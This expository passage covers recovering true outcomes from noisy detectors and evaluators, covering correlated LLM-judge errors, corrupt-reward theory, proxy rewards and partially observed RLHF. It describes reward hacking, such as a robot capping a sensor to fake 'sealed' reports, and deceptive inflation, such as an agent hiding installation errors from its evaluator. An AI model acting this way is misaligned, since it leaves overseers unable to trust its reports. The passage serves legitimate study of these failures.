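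For a yes-or-no event, K = 2 and the rows of a detector's matrix are (1 − a, a) and (b, 1 − b). Its determinant is 1 − a − b, which is J, so the matrix has Kruskal rank 2 if J is nonzero and rank 1 if J is zero.

The ranks of three informative detectors add up to 6, which meets the theorem's requirement of 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. The ranks of two informative detectors add up to only 4, and the requirement is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. If one of three detectors is useless, the total is 5, which is below the required 6.

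Counting unknowns also shows that at least three detectors are needed. Three detectors have six error rates, and the event's probability p brings the number of unknowns to seven. Their yes-or-no reports can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of the frequencies are independent. With two detectors, there are five unknowns and only three independent frequencies.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient, so falling short of it doesn't prove that two reports are too few. Liu and colleagues prove that separately, for reports that share the same a and b, with a pair of explanations that two reports can't tell apart:

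| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| False-negative rate b | 0.2 | 0.242 |
| False-positive rate a | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| One report positive | 62% | 62% |
| Both of two positive | 46% | 46% |
| Both of two negative | 22% | 22% |
| All of three positive | 36.1% | 34.8% |

The first three frequencies match, apart from rounding in the parameters, but the fourth doesn't. Their theorem therefore states that three informative, independent reports with the same error rates are both necessary and sufficient. This applies to designers who know nothing else, since a designer with anchor points can manage with a single report per case. The theorem also assumes the frequencies are known. Three reports on one repair reveal very little, so the company needs three reports on each of many repairs.

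### Working back from three sensors

Suppose the company adds a microphone, to pick up hissing, and a heat camera. The robot seals 30% of its leaks, and the three sensors have J = 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, but the company sees only three columns of ones and zeros.

From these it can calculate each sensor's average, the covariance of each pair, and the third central moment, which is the average product of all three sensors' deviations from their averages. Each report equals a + J × E plus an error that averages zero whether or not the leak is sealed. If the errors are independent, they drop out, which leaves

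cov(i, j) = p(1 − p)JᵢJⱼ

third moment = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)J₁J₂J₃.

With enough repairs, the company finds covariances of 0.0882 for the gas sensor and microphone, 0.0735 for the gas sensor and camera, and 0.063 for the microphone and camera. The third moment is 0.01764. It can then work backwards:

1. Square the third moment and divide by the product of the three covariances. The J's cancel, leaving (1 − 2p)² / p(1 − p) = 0.762.
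2. Write v for p(1 − p). Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4v, the equation becomes 1/v − 4 = 0.762, so v = 0.21 and p is either 0.3 or 0.7.
3. Multiply the gas sensor's two covariances and divide by v times the third covariance. The result is J₁² = 0.0882 × 0.0735 / (0.21 × 0.063) = 0.49, so J₁ = 0.7 if it is positive.
4. Divide the gas sensor's covariances by vJ₁ = 0.147 to get J₂ = 0.6 and J₃ = 0.5.
5. The third moment is positive and so are the J's, so 1 − 2p must be positive too, and p = 0.3. The alternative, p = 0.7 with all three J's negative, is the swapped solution.
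6. Use the averages to separate a from b. The gas sensor reports "sealed" 31% of the time, so a = 0.31 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.1 and b = 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the microphone's average is 33% and the camera's 45%, the microphone has a = 0.15 and b = 0.25, and the camera has a = 0.3 and b = 0.2.

The company has recovered all seven unknowns without opening any pipes. It still doesn't know which leaks are sealed, but it can calculate the probability that each one is. If all three sensors report "sealed", the probability is 98%, and if none does, it is just under 1%.

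The third moment is the weak point. With 1,000 repairs its standard error is about 0.0035, a fifth of its value, so the estimates would be rough. (How to estimate error rates well in practice is a separate problem.)

### Borrowing reports from similar cases

Most datasets have only one report per case, so Zhu and colleagues also use the reports of similar cases. If an example and its two nearest neighbours all have the same true label, their three reported labels can serve as three reports on one event, even if the designer doesn't know the true label. Zhu and colleagues count how often one, two and three labels agree, and prove that these frequencies determine the error rates. To rule out swapped solutions, they assume that the correct label is the most likely one for every class. For a yes-or-no event, this means a and b are both below one half, which is stricter than a + b < 1.

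In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 99.99% of examples had the same class as both of their nearest neighbours when similarity was measured with a network trained on correct labels. The figure fell to about 80% when 40% of the network's training labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell to about 68%.

The method suits photographs because a photograph's content determines its class. But two nearly identical repairs can turn out differently by luck, and then their reports describe different events.

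Measurements can also substitute for reports. Liu and colleagues prove that a single report is enough if each case has at least K informative features that are conditionally independent given the truth. For a leak, K = 2, so the gas sensor's report, the loudness of the hiss and the temperature of the pipe could be enough. However, the error rates must be the same for all cases. If they differ between straight pipes and joints, the company can analyse the two groups separately. If it doesn't know which repairs belong to which group, the theorem requires 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 7 features instead of two.

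### How shared errors imitate the event

The calculation with three sensors assumes that the event causes all their agreement. Suppose instead that the robot seals nothing, but leaves a smear of sealant across all three sensors on 30% of pipes. The smear makes them report "sealed" as often as a good repair did in the example above. The company then sees the same averages, covariances and third moment, and calculates that the robot seals 30% of its leaks. Kruskal's theorem guarantees that only one hidden yes-or-no variable, apart from its mirror image, fits the reports, but that variable may be the presence of a smear rather than the repair the company wants to reward.

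Partial sharing distorts the answer less visibly. Suppose the robot does seal 30% of its leaks, but the gas sensor and the microphone share some errors, which add 0.03 to their covariance after good and failed repairs alike. The calculation now gives:

| | True value | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of leaks sealed | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| J of the gas sensor | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| J of the microphone | 0.60 | 0.68 |
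| J of the heat camera | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The calculation overstates the accuracy of the two sensors that make the same mistakes and understates the accuracy of the independent one. The calculated error rates all lie between 0 and 1, so they give no sign of the problem. A designer who gave more weight to sensors with higher J would favour the two that share mistakes.

Sensors can make errors on the same repairs without affecting each other, if they are less accurate on the same kinds of cases. For example, suppose the gas sensor and the microphone each pass 2% of failed repairs on straight pipe and 50% at joints, and that a sixth of the failures are at joints. Each sensor then passes 10% of failures overall (a = 0.1). If their errors were independent, 1% of failures would pass both sensors, but here 4.2% do. Analysing joints separately would solve this, provided the company knew that joints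 were the reason.

### Nine judges and about two votes

A designer training a language model can easily get many reports on one answer by asking several other models to judge it. Liu and colleagues warned that labels from similarly trained models are likely to depend on each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strong this dependence is.

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. There were 1,000 items from a dataset called MNLI, and 100 people had labelled each of them. Kohli took the majority of the 100 as the correct answer and recorded which items each model got wrong. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes among k judges:

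k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With this correlation, the number can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges vote.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. On 29 of these they also agreed on the same wrong answer, so 9.1% of their 319 unanimous verdicts were false. Kohli calculates that if the models had erred independently, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. A simulation in which the same models erred independently predicted about 94%. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others, but this explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer division of items by difficulty.

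"Contradiction" was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items, but it accounted for about half of the wrong answers on the items that all nine models got wrong. A procedure that infers a hidden variable from the judges' agreement would therefore partly recover what language models tend to label as a contradiction, rather than what people would label as one.

Kohli tested a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates every judge's error rates and the true answers together from the votes alone, assuming that the judges' errors are independent. On MNLI it was right 70.7% of the time, worse than counting votes. On another dataset it did slightly better than counting votes, 89.5% against 88.7%, but the best single judge reached 91.2%.

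Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance, they were equivalent to 1.99. Asking the models to reason step by step on MNLI raised the correlation to 0.456.

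### Choosing detectors that fail differently

Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. In Kohli's study, models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different developers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. On 400 RewardBench items, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models were right only 63% of the time but worth 3.75 independent votes.

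The errors of a frontier model and a small one had a correlation of just 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, though the mixed panel's majority accuracy was 91.5%, against 93.3% for the three best models alone. But a designer who wants to recover error rates needs independence more than accuracy, since Kruskal's condition requires only that J is not zero. Frontier models and small models can provide two reports with nearly unrelated errors, and the third would have to come from something else, such as a test suite or a person.

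### Testing for independence

With three detectors, the company can't test the assumption, because seven observations determine seven unknowns and leave nothing over. A fourth detector adds two unknowns and eight observations. If the errors are independent, the covariances must then satisfy

cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) = cov(1,3) × cov(2,4) = cov(1,4) × cov(2,3),

because each product equals [p(1 − p)]²J₁J₂J₃J₄. If the company adds a fourth sensor with J = 0.8, all three products are 0.0074. When the gas sensor and microphone share errors as before, the first product rises to 0.0099 and the other two stay the same. The company then knows that the errors are not independent, but not which pair is responsible, because the first product would also rise if the camera and the fourth sensor shared errors.

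A more direct test uses a small set of cases whose truth is known. The designer records each detector's errors on these cases and calculates how the errors correlate across detectors, as both studies of judges did. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items. Hossain and colleagues found that the reference answers don't have to be perfect. When they flipped up to 10% of them, the average correlation among their ten judges moved only from 0.208 to 0.226.

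The average correlation can still be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can make majority decisions less reliable while the average correlation falls, so it is better to look at the correlation for every pair of judges.

A fourth sensor can expose a mistake that two sensors share, but not one that all four respond to instead of the event. If the robot seals nothing and smears all four sensors, the three products are equal again. Only checking the pipe itself would reveal that it still leaks.

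## Looking for a second objective that fits the same reports

The calculations that recover an event from reports work only if the error rates stay the same from case to case or differ only between groups the designer can tell apart. A robot can break this condition by its own actions, for example by putting a plastic cap over the gas sensor. No gas then reaches the sensor, so it reports "sealed" whether or not the pipe is sealed, which gives a = 1, b = 0 and J = 0.

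"Seal the leak" and "make the sensor report 'sealed'" now fit the same data. If we ignore the sensor's ordinary errors for the moment, the two objectives compare like this:

| Situation | Report | Reward for sealing the leak | Reward for a "sealed" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak sealed, no cap | "sealed" | 1 | 1 |
| Leak open, no cap | "not sealed" | 0 | 0 |
| Leak sealed, cap on | "sealed" | 1 | 1 |
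| Leak open, cap on | "sealed" | 0 | 1 |

The two objectives differ only when a leak is open under a capped sensor, and the sensor reports "sealed" in that case whichever objective the company has. The cap has caused a false report if the company wants sealed leaks, but nothing has gone wrong if it wants "sealed" reports. More reports won't show which objective the company has, even if the robot caps the sensor a thousand times.

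*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a published counterpart. An agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and if it steps into a bucket, every plant looks watered to it. It is unclear how the agent could know that the bucket only changes what it sees, and is not a clever solution like turning on a sprinkler. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan used a version of this task in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). An agent trained on what it saw earned a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for a simple hand-made policy and 8.54 for an agent trained on the true reward.

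Average error rates reveal little about problems of this kind. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced labelling errors with known causes, for example by lowering the contrast of a photograph until a dog looked like a black cat. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on this data in ways they did not fail on data where fallible raters had mislabelled a similar share.

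A designer can rule out the cap by assuming that a + b < 1, because a + b is exactly 1 with the cap on. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, let a and b vary from case to case but make this assumption in every case. The assumption ensures that the report always carries some information about the truth.

### The corrupt-reward model

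Everitt and colleagues give a formal model of such cases, the *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*. It has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each state s has a true reward R(s), which the learner never sees. It sees

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s)),

where C_s, the *corruption function*, can be different in every state. Without the cap, C_s leaves the reward as it is. With the cap on, C_s turns every true reward into 1. The state has to include whatever affects the sensor, so an open leak with the cap and an open leak without it count as two states.

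The corruption in this model is deterministic, so repeated visits to a state always give the same observed reward. This is the main difference from ordinary sensor noise, which a learner can average out.

The learner knows the class of tasks it might face, but not which one it is in. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for that task. *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret over the tasks in the class.

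Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because all their examples violate it. In one, an agent playing a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, although it lost every race. The cap also violates the assumption, since it changes the reward for an open leak from 0 to 1, the largest error possible.

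### Reversing the reward in every state

If the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, no learner can do well in all of its tasks. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. The proof pairs each task with its opposite:

1. Take any task with true reward R and corruption C. Define a second task with the same states, actions and transitions, but with true reward R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s). Whatever was good is now bad.
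2. Change the corruption to match: C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).
3. The observed reward in the second task is C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the first.
4. A policy can respond only to the states and rewards it has observed. These are the same in both tasks, so under any given policy every history has the same probability in both.
5. At each step the two true rewards add up to 1. If a policy earns an expected total of G over t steps in the first task, it earns t − G in the second.
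6. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the first task, and m the least. The most that any policy can earn in the second is then t − m.
7. The policy's regret is M − G in the first task and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first task. If we choose the first task to make this difference as large as possible, it is also the largest regret any policy can have anywhere in the class. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that maximum.

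Suppose the robot visits 100 pipes and seals each one or leaves it open. In one task, the company wants the pipes sealed. In the other, they are relief vents that should stay open, and the sensor's output is reversed. A robot that seals 80 pipes has a regret of 20 in the first task and 80 in the second. A robot that seals 50, perhaps by tossing a coin, has a regret of 50 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

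Proofs that learning is impossible often show that two different truths produce the same data. Diochnos describes a standard technique of this type, the method of induced distributions, for cases where an adversary has corrupted the learner's examples.

Steps 1 and 2 are the label swap again. If the error rates are the same in every state, one assumption about the sign of J rules it out. If they vary by state, the designer has to consider a separate swap in each one, so with ten states and rewards of 0 or 1, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 true reward functions fit the same observations. Only one remains if J is positive in every state. But J is 0 in states where the cap is on, so both values of the true reward remain possible there.

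Everitt and colleagues say the theorem isn't surprising, because a class that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. It is also less alarming than it may sound, because a designer would rarely take seriously an objective such as making the company's pipes leak, even if it fits the reports.

### When only a few states are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues' other negative result shows that assuming corruption is rare may not help, even when combined with several other favourable assumptions.

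They divide the states into safe ones, where the observed reward is always correct, and risky ones, of which at most q are corrupt. They also make the environment easy:

- The learner can get from any state to any other, so it can never become trapped.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are plentiful. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

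They then consider two idealised learners. One maximises the observed reward. The other is Bayesian and treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. It starts with a *prior* (its initial belief about which task it faces), updates that belief as it observes rewards, and maximises the expected true reward. We might hope this learner would recognise and avoid suspicious rewards.

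The theorem says that for any number of risky states from q upwards, where q is at least 2, there is a class of tasks that meets all these assumptions and in which both learners have a worst-case regret per step, in the long run, of

1 − 1/(number of risky states).

Rewards are at most 1, so with many risky states this is nearly the worst regret possible.

To see why, suppose the robot can work at any of ten sites, all risky, and that at most two are corrupt. It visits them all and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. At least two explanations fit:

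| Site | Observed reward | True reward if no site is corrupt | True reward if sites 1 and 10 are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Both explanations satisfy every assumption, since the second only swaps the true rewards of two sites. The learner that maximises observed reward goes to site 10 and stays there. The Bayesian learner does the same if it assigns corruption a low probability. If the second explanation is true, a learner that stays there earns 0.1 per step instead of 1.0, for a regret of 0.9, or 1 − 1/10.

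The example also shows why the theorem needs two corrupt sites. If only site 10 were corrupt, with a true reward of 0.1, then two of the ten sites would have a true reward of 0.1, but the assumption about plentiful rewards allows only one.

### What the prior does

The prior determines which explanation the Bayesian learner acts on. Both explanations predict every observation equally well, so no observation can change the ratio of their probabilities. If the prior makes "no site is corrupt" 99 times as likely as "sites 1 and 10 are corrupt", the first will still be 99 times as likely after a million steps.

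If a different prior led the learner to prefer site 7, there would be another task with the same observations in which site 7 has a true reward of 0.1 and site 1 has a true reward of 1.0. The proof requires only that in some task, after seeing every reward, the learner strictly prefers one state to all the others. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors have this property, although some very uniform ones may not.

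The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that a learner can be badly wrong without ever finding out, but not that this is likely. If there is only a 1% chance that sites 1 and 10 are corrupt, and a 99% chance that no site is, then going to site 10 loses an average of 0.009 per step, and no other choice would do better.

Second, the designer may know how the sensor fails, which the theorem's learner does not. If the company knows that a cap makes the sensor report "sealed", it can tell the robot to ignore reports from capped sensors, so the danger comes from ways of fooling the sensor that nobody has thought of. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't apply when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, because the designer can then define a reward that isn't corrupt.

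The theorem also assumes that the learner sees a state's reward only while in that state. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the learner find out about a state's reward from other states (decoupled feedback) or having it choose at random among many high-reward states (quantilisation).

Everitt and colleagues ran Q-learning, an ordinary learning algorithm, on a small grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four good tiles. The corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while the good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, the algorithm had averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward of between 0.01 and 0.03. Adding good tiles hardly helped, because the algorithm spent almost all its time on the corrupt one.

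### Relative signal strength

Results about classifiers are much more encouraging, even when errors depend on the situation. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that a learner that ignores the errors is close to the best possible.

Their theory concerns a learner that predicts the true label of a case x after training on noisy labels. Let η(x) be the probability that the true label is positive, and η̃(x) the probability that the noisy label is. For a yes-or-no label, the *relative signal strength* at x is

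(η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½),

or 0 if this is negative. The denominator measures how clearly the truth favours one label, and the numerator how clearly the noisy labels do. The strength is 0 when the noisy labels favour the wrong answer. (If η(x) is exactly ½, either prediction is equally good, and the strength counts as infinite.)

With the leak sensor's ordinary errors restored, η̃ = 0.1 + 0.7η as long as the cap is off:

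| Kind of repair | Chance that the leak is sealed | Chance of a "sealed" report | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pipe | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Worn joint | 0.55 | 0.485 | 0 |
| Corroded valve | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Open leak, cap on | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Worn joints have no signal strength because the sensor misses good repairs more often than it passes bad ones. Most repairs at worn joints work, but the sensor reports most of them as "not sealed". This happens whenever the chance of success is between 50% and 57%. A designer who knows a and b can correct for it by predicting "sealed" when the report rate is above 45% instead of 50%. No such adjustment can solve the problem with the cap, because the sensor gives the same report whether or not the leak is sealed.

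Now suppose the signal strength is greater than some number κ for all but a share ε of cases, and the learner has n training examples. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues compare the learner's error rate with that of the best possible classifier. For yes-or-no labels, they prove that any learning method will, in the worst case, have an excess error of at least

ε/2 + a term of order (1/κ) × √(1/n).

A learner that simply picks the classifier that best fits the noisy labels has an excess error of at most

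ε + a term of order (1/κ) × √(V/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and the family must include the best classifier for the noisy labels.

The first term in each bound comes from cases with little or no signal. The proof of the lower bound constructs cases like the capped sensor, in which the noisy label is always the same and so carries no information about the truth. No learner can do better there than guess at random, which is wrong half the time. A learner that follows the labels may be wrong every time, which is why its bound has ε instead of ε/2. It could guess in those cases instead only if it had a way to detect where the signal is missing.

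In the remaining cases, the more likely noisy label is also the more likely true label, so a classifier that learns to predict the noisy labels also learns to predict the true ones. Weak signals only slow this learning. With κ = 0.5, a small excess error in predicting the noisy labels at most doubles when predicting the true ones. More examples shrink this part of the error towards zero, but they don't reduce ε.

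This explains why classifiers can do well with labels that are often wrong. In one set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs, 40% are incorrect, but Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most about 4% of the photographs. They ignored the errors and trained a linear classifier on these labels, using image features from a network that had learned without labels. The classifier was right 95.7% of the time. When they trained a whole network on noisy labels instead, it overfitted, so ignoring the errors is safe only if the model is too simple to memorise them.

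Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They show that the unavoidable error grows in proportion to the noise level, and that simply fitting the noisy labels achieves the best possible dependence on that level.

### Choosing where to be judged

The two sets of results are consistent because the bounds for classifiers are averages over a fixed distribution, whereas a policy can choose its cases. If 1% of pipes have a capped sensor, a classifier that is wrong about all of them loses 1% in accuracy. But a robot rewarded for "sealed" reports can cap every sensor, which raises ε from 0.01 to 1.

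Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy reward because it correlates with the true reward under some familiar pattern of behaviour, the *base policy*. Training then moves the learner to states that are rare under the base policy, where the correlation may not hold. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, which normally goes with shorter journeys. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. The true reward, based on total commuting time, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

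They also prove a bound that depends on how far the policy has moved. If r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and we measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [observed gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's distribution of time over states and actions differs from the old policy's. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of the new frequency of each state and action divided by the old one, minus 1.

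Suppose a robot meets 1,000 leaks. It seals 495, tries and fails to seal 495, and caps the sensor on the other 10 without sealing them. The expected reports are 0.8, 0.1 and 1 respectively, and their correlation with the true reward is 0.97. Suppose the robot then learns to cap every sensor. Its average observed reward rises from 0.46 to 1, a gain of 1.54 standard deviations, but χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by at most 1.00 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 0.99, from 0.495 to 0. If the robot had never used a cap before, χ² would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

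Classifying and ranking policies also require different information from the reports. Classifying requires only knowing which label is more likely. The sensor fails to identify that label for worn joints, but its reports can still be used to rank policies there because J is positive.

Reinforcement learning can also tolerate arbitrary errors if no state's reports are always wrong. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study a learner whose reward is replaced by an arbitrary number with probability ε at each step, where ε is now the corruption rate and is below one half. Their method discards extreme rewards and averages the rest. The error in its estimates of each action's value shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, down to a floor of order √ε, and they prove that no method can avoid a floor of this order. But the cap corrupts every report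 in the states where it is on, so the learner learns nothing from collecting more of them.

### Whether a rival can do harm

A second objective that fits the reports is harmless if it ranks policies the same way as the intended one. Skalse and others (2022) proposed a definition of *reward hacking* that requires a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Their main theorem, as restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), applies when the available policies include some policy and all slight variations of it. In that case, two rewards that never rank a pair in opposite orders must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value.

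Training by small adjustments explores this sort of set. If the objective "make the sensor report 'sealed'" does not rank policies in the same way as "seal the leak", it will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. We can't tell from the theorem how bad the reversal is, or whether training will ever reach it.

The situation is better if the company only has to choose from a short list of finished policies. For any finite list, a theorem guarantees that there is a different but useful reward that never reverses the order of two policies, provided that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one straight line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition, which the original theorem left out. However, the sensor's report may not be such a reward.

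### Constructing a rival objective

A designer can look for a harmful rival before training starts:

1. **Write down the rival.** The simplest is always available: "make the detector report the event". Others come from asking what the detector responds to directly. The gas sensor responds to gas, so "keep gas away from the sensor" is another rival, and it suggests more ways to go wrong than a cap does.
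2. **List the states where the rival and the intended objective differ.** Include states that the robot has never visited but could reach, and note which actions lead to them.
3. **For each of these states, ask whether any observation would differ.** Compare what the company would see if the leak were sealed with what it would see if the leak were open. Consider every available source of evidence as well as the report that determines the reward.

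For the repair robot, the list might begin like this:

| State | Report | What would reveal the open leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leak open, cap on the sensor | "sealed" | A photograph of the sensor, or a pressure test |
| Leak open, fan blowing the gas away | "sealed" | A pressure test, or a second reading with the fan off |
| Leak open, supply valve shut | "sealed" | A pressure test, or a reading after the valve reopens |
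| Leak plugged with something that fails after a month | "sealed" | Nothing on the day of the repair |

A microphone would not help in the third row, because a pipe with no gas in it doesn't hiss. In the last row, the pipe would pass even a pressure test until the plug failed, so the company would have to wait or test the material separately.

The second objective has to fit all the observations, and it may do so when combined with different beliefs about something other than the reward. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a robot learns by watching a person instead of receiving a reward. There are two places, and whenever the robot is in the second, it sees the person act as if to stay there. Half the time, they end up in the first place anyway. The person may want to stay but succeed only half the time, or may be trying to leave and succeed half the time, while something in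 the second place makes the robot misread the action. Both explanations predict the same observations. A robot that considers misreading unlikely will stay in the second place for good, which is the worst thing it could do if the person wanted to leave.

If some observation would differ between the two objectives, the company can collect it. If none would, the company can add a detector, put the state out of reach (for example, by fixing a cage around the sensor), or rely on an assumption that it can't test. Adding a detector creates a new rival objective, "make both detectors report 'sealed'", so the designer has to repeat the search. The second detector is still worthwhile if the robot would find it much harder to fool both detectors than to seal the leak.

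## Handling rewards from people who see only part of what happened

Suppose the company replaces the gas sensor with a supervisor, who looks through the robot's logs and photographs and chooses the better of two shifts. The supervisor may notice a plastic cap in a photograph, but also has to guess at whatever the logs and photographs leave out, and that guess affects the reward. If the supervisor assumes that a repair went well unless the log mentions a failure, the robot gets more reward by keeping failures out of the log.

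Many language models learn from judgements of this kind. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the predicted reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see less than the learner does.

### From observations to choices

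A *trajectory*, s, is the full sequence of states in one episode, and G(s) is its return. For an evaluator who sees everything, the usual model of choice is

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β[G(s) − G(s′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better trajectory. If β = 1 and one trajectory's return is higher by 1, the evaluator picks it 73% of the time. The learner can run this calculation backwards, inferring a difference of 1 from a rate of 73%. With enough comparisons, it can work out G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

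In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations, o, such as a log. They form a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each trajectory that might lie behind the log, and rate the log by its expected return under that belief:

(B·G)(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s).

They then choose between two logs using the formula above, with these ratings in place of the true returns. The belief can be any probability distribution, accurate or not. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, but they consider the model optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

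Now suppose the learning algorithm wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, O(s), the algorithm recovers

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

which is the return that the evaluator expects after seeing the log of s. Training then maximises J_obs, the policy's average G_obs, instead of J, its average true return.

The two averages would be equal if the evaluator knew the learner's exact policy and reasoned perfectly from it. A supervisor who knew how often the robot hid its failures would rate some shifts too high and others too low, and the errors would cancel. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, and the supervisor would also have to keep track of a policy that changes throughout training.

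### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G, or zero. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for a policy's averages of the two. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures of a policy relative to some reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: E⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs. The policy looks better, and the evaluator overrates it more.
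- *Overjustification*: E⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J. The evaluator underrates the policy less, but it does worse.

A robot that covers its failed repairs with a tarpaulin could meet the first definition. A robot that photographs every good repair from twelve angles, and so has time for fewer repairs, could meet the second. Neither definition requires the robot to intend anything.

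Their theorem again assumes that each trajectory always produces the same observations. Take a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs, and another that is best by J_obs but not by J. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short:

1. For every trajectory, G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.
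2. Moving from the first policy to the second raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side goes up.
3. The right side must go up too, so E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls.
4. If E⁺ rises, the second policy shows deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If E⁻ falls, it shows overjustification, because J has also fallen.

The theorem gives no upper or lower bound on the damage. It also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

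### Hiding an error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that the log still shows a success but doesn't show a failure.

Installing the driver gives a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The evaluator dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure subtracts another 1. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time.

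If the log mentions only the driver, either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely rates the log at −2. The agent's options then compare like this:

| After installing the driver | Average true return (J) | Average rating (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

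The best policy is to try to install CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. Failures happen half the time, and each hidden failure gets a rating of −2 instead of −5. The average overestimate, E⁺, is therefore 1.5, compared with 0 for the best policy, so the agent shows deceptive inflation.

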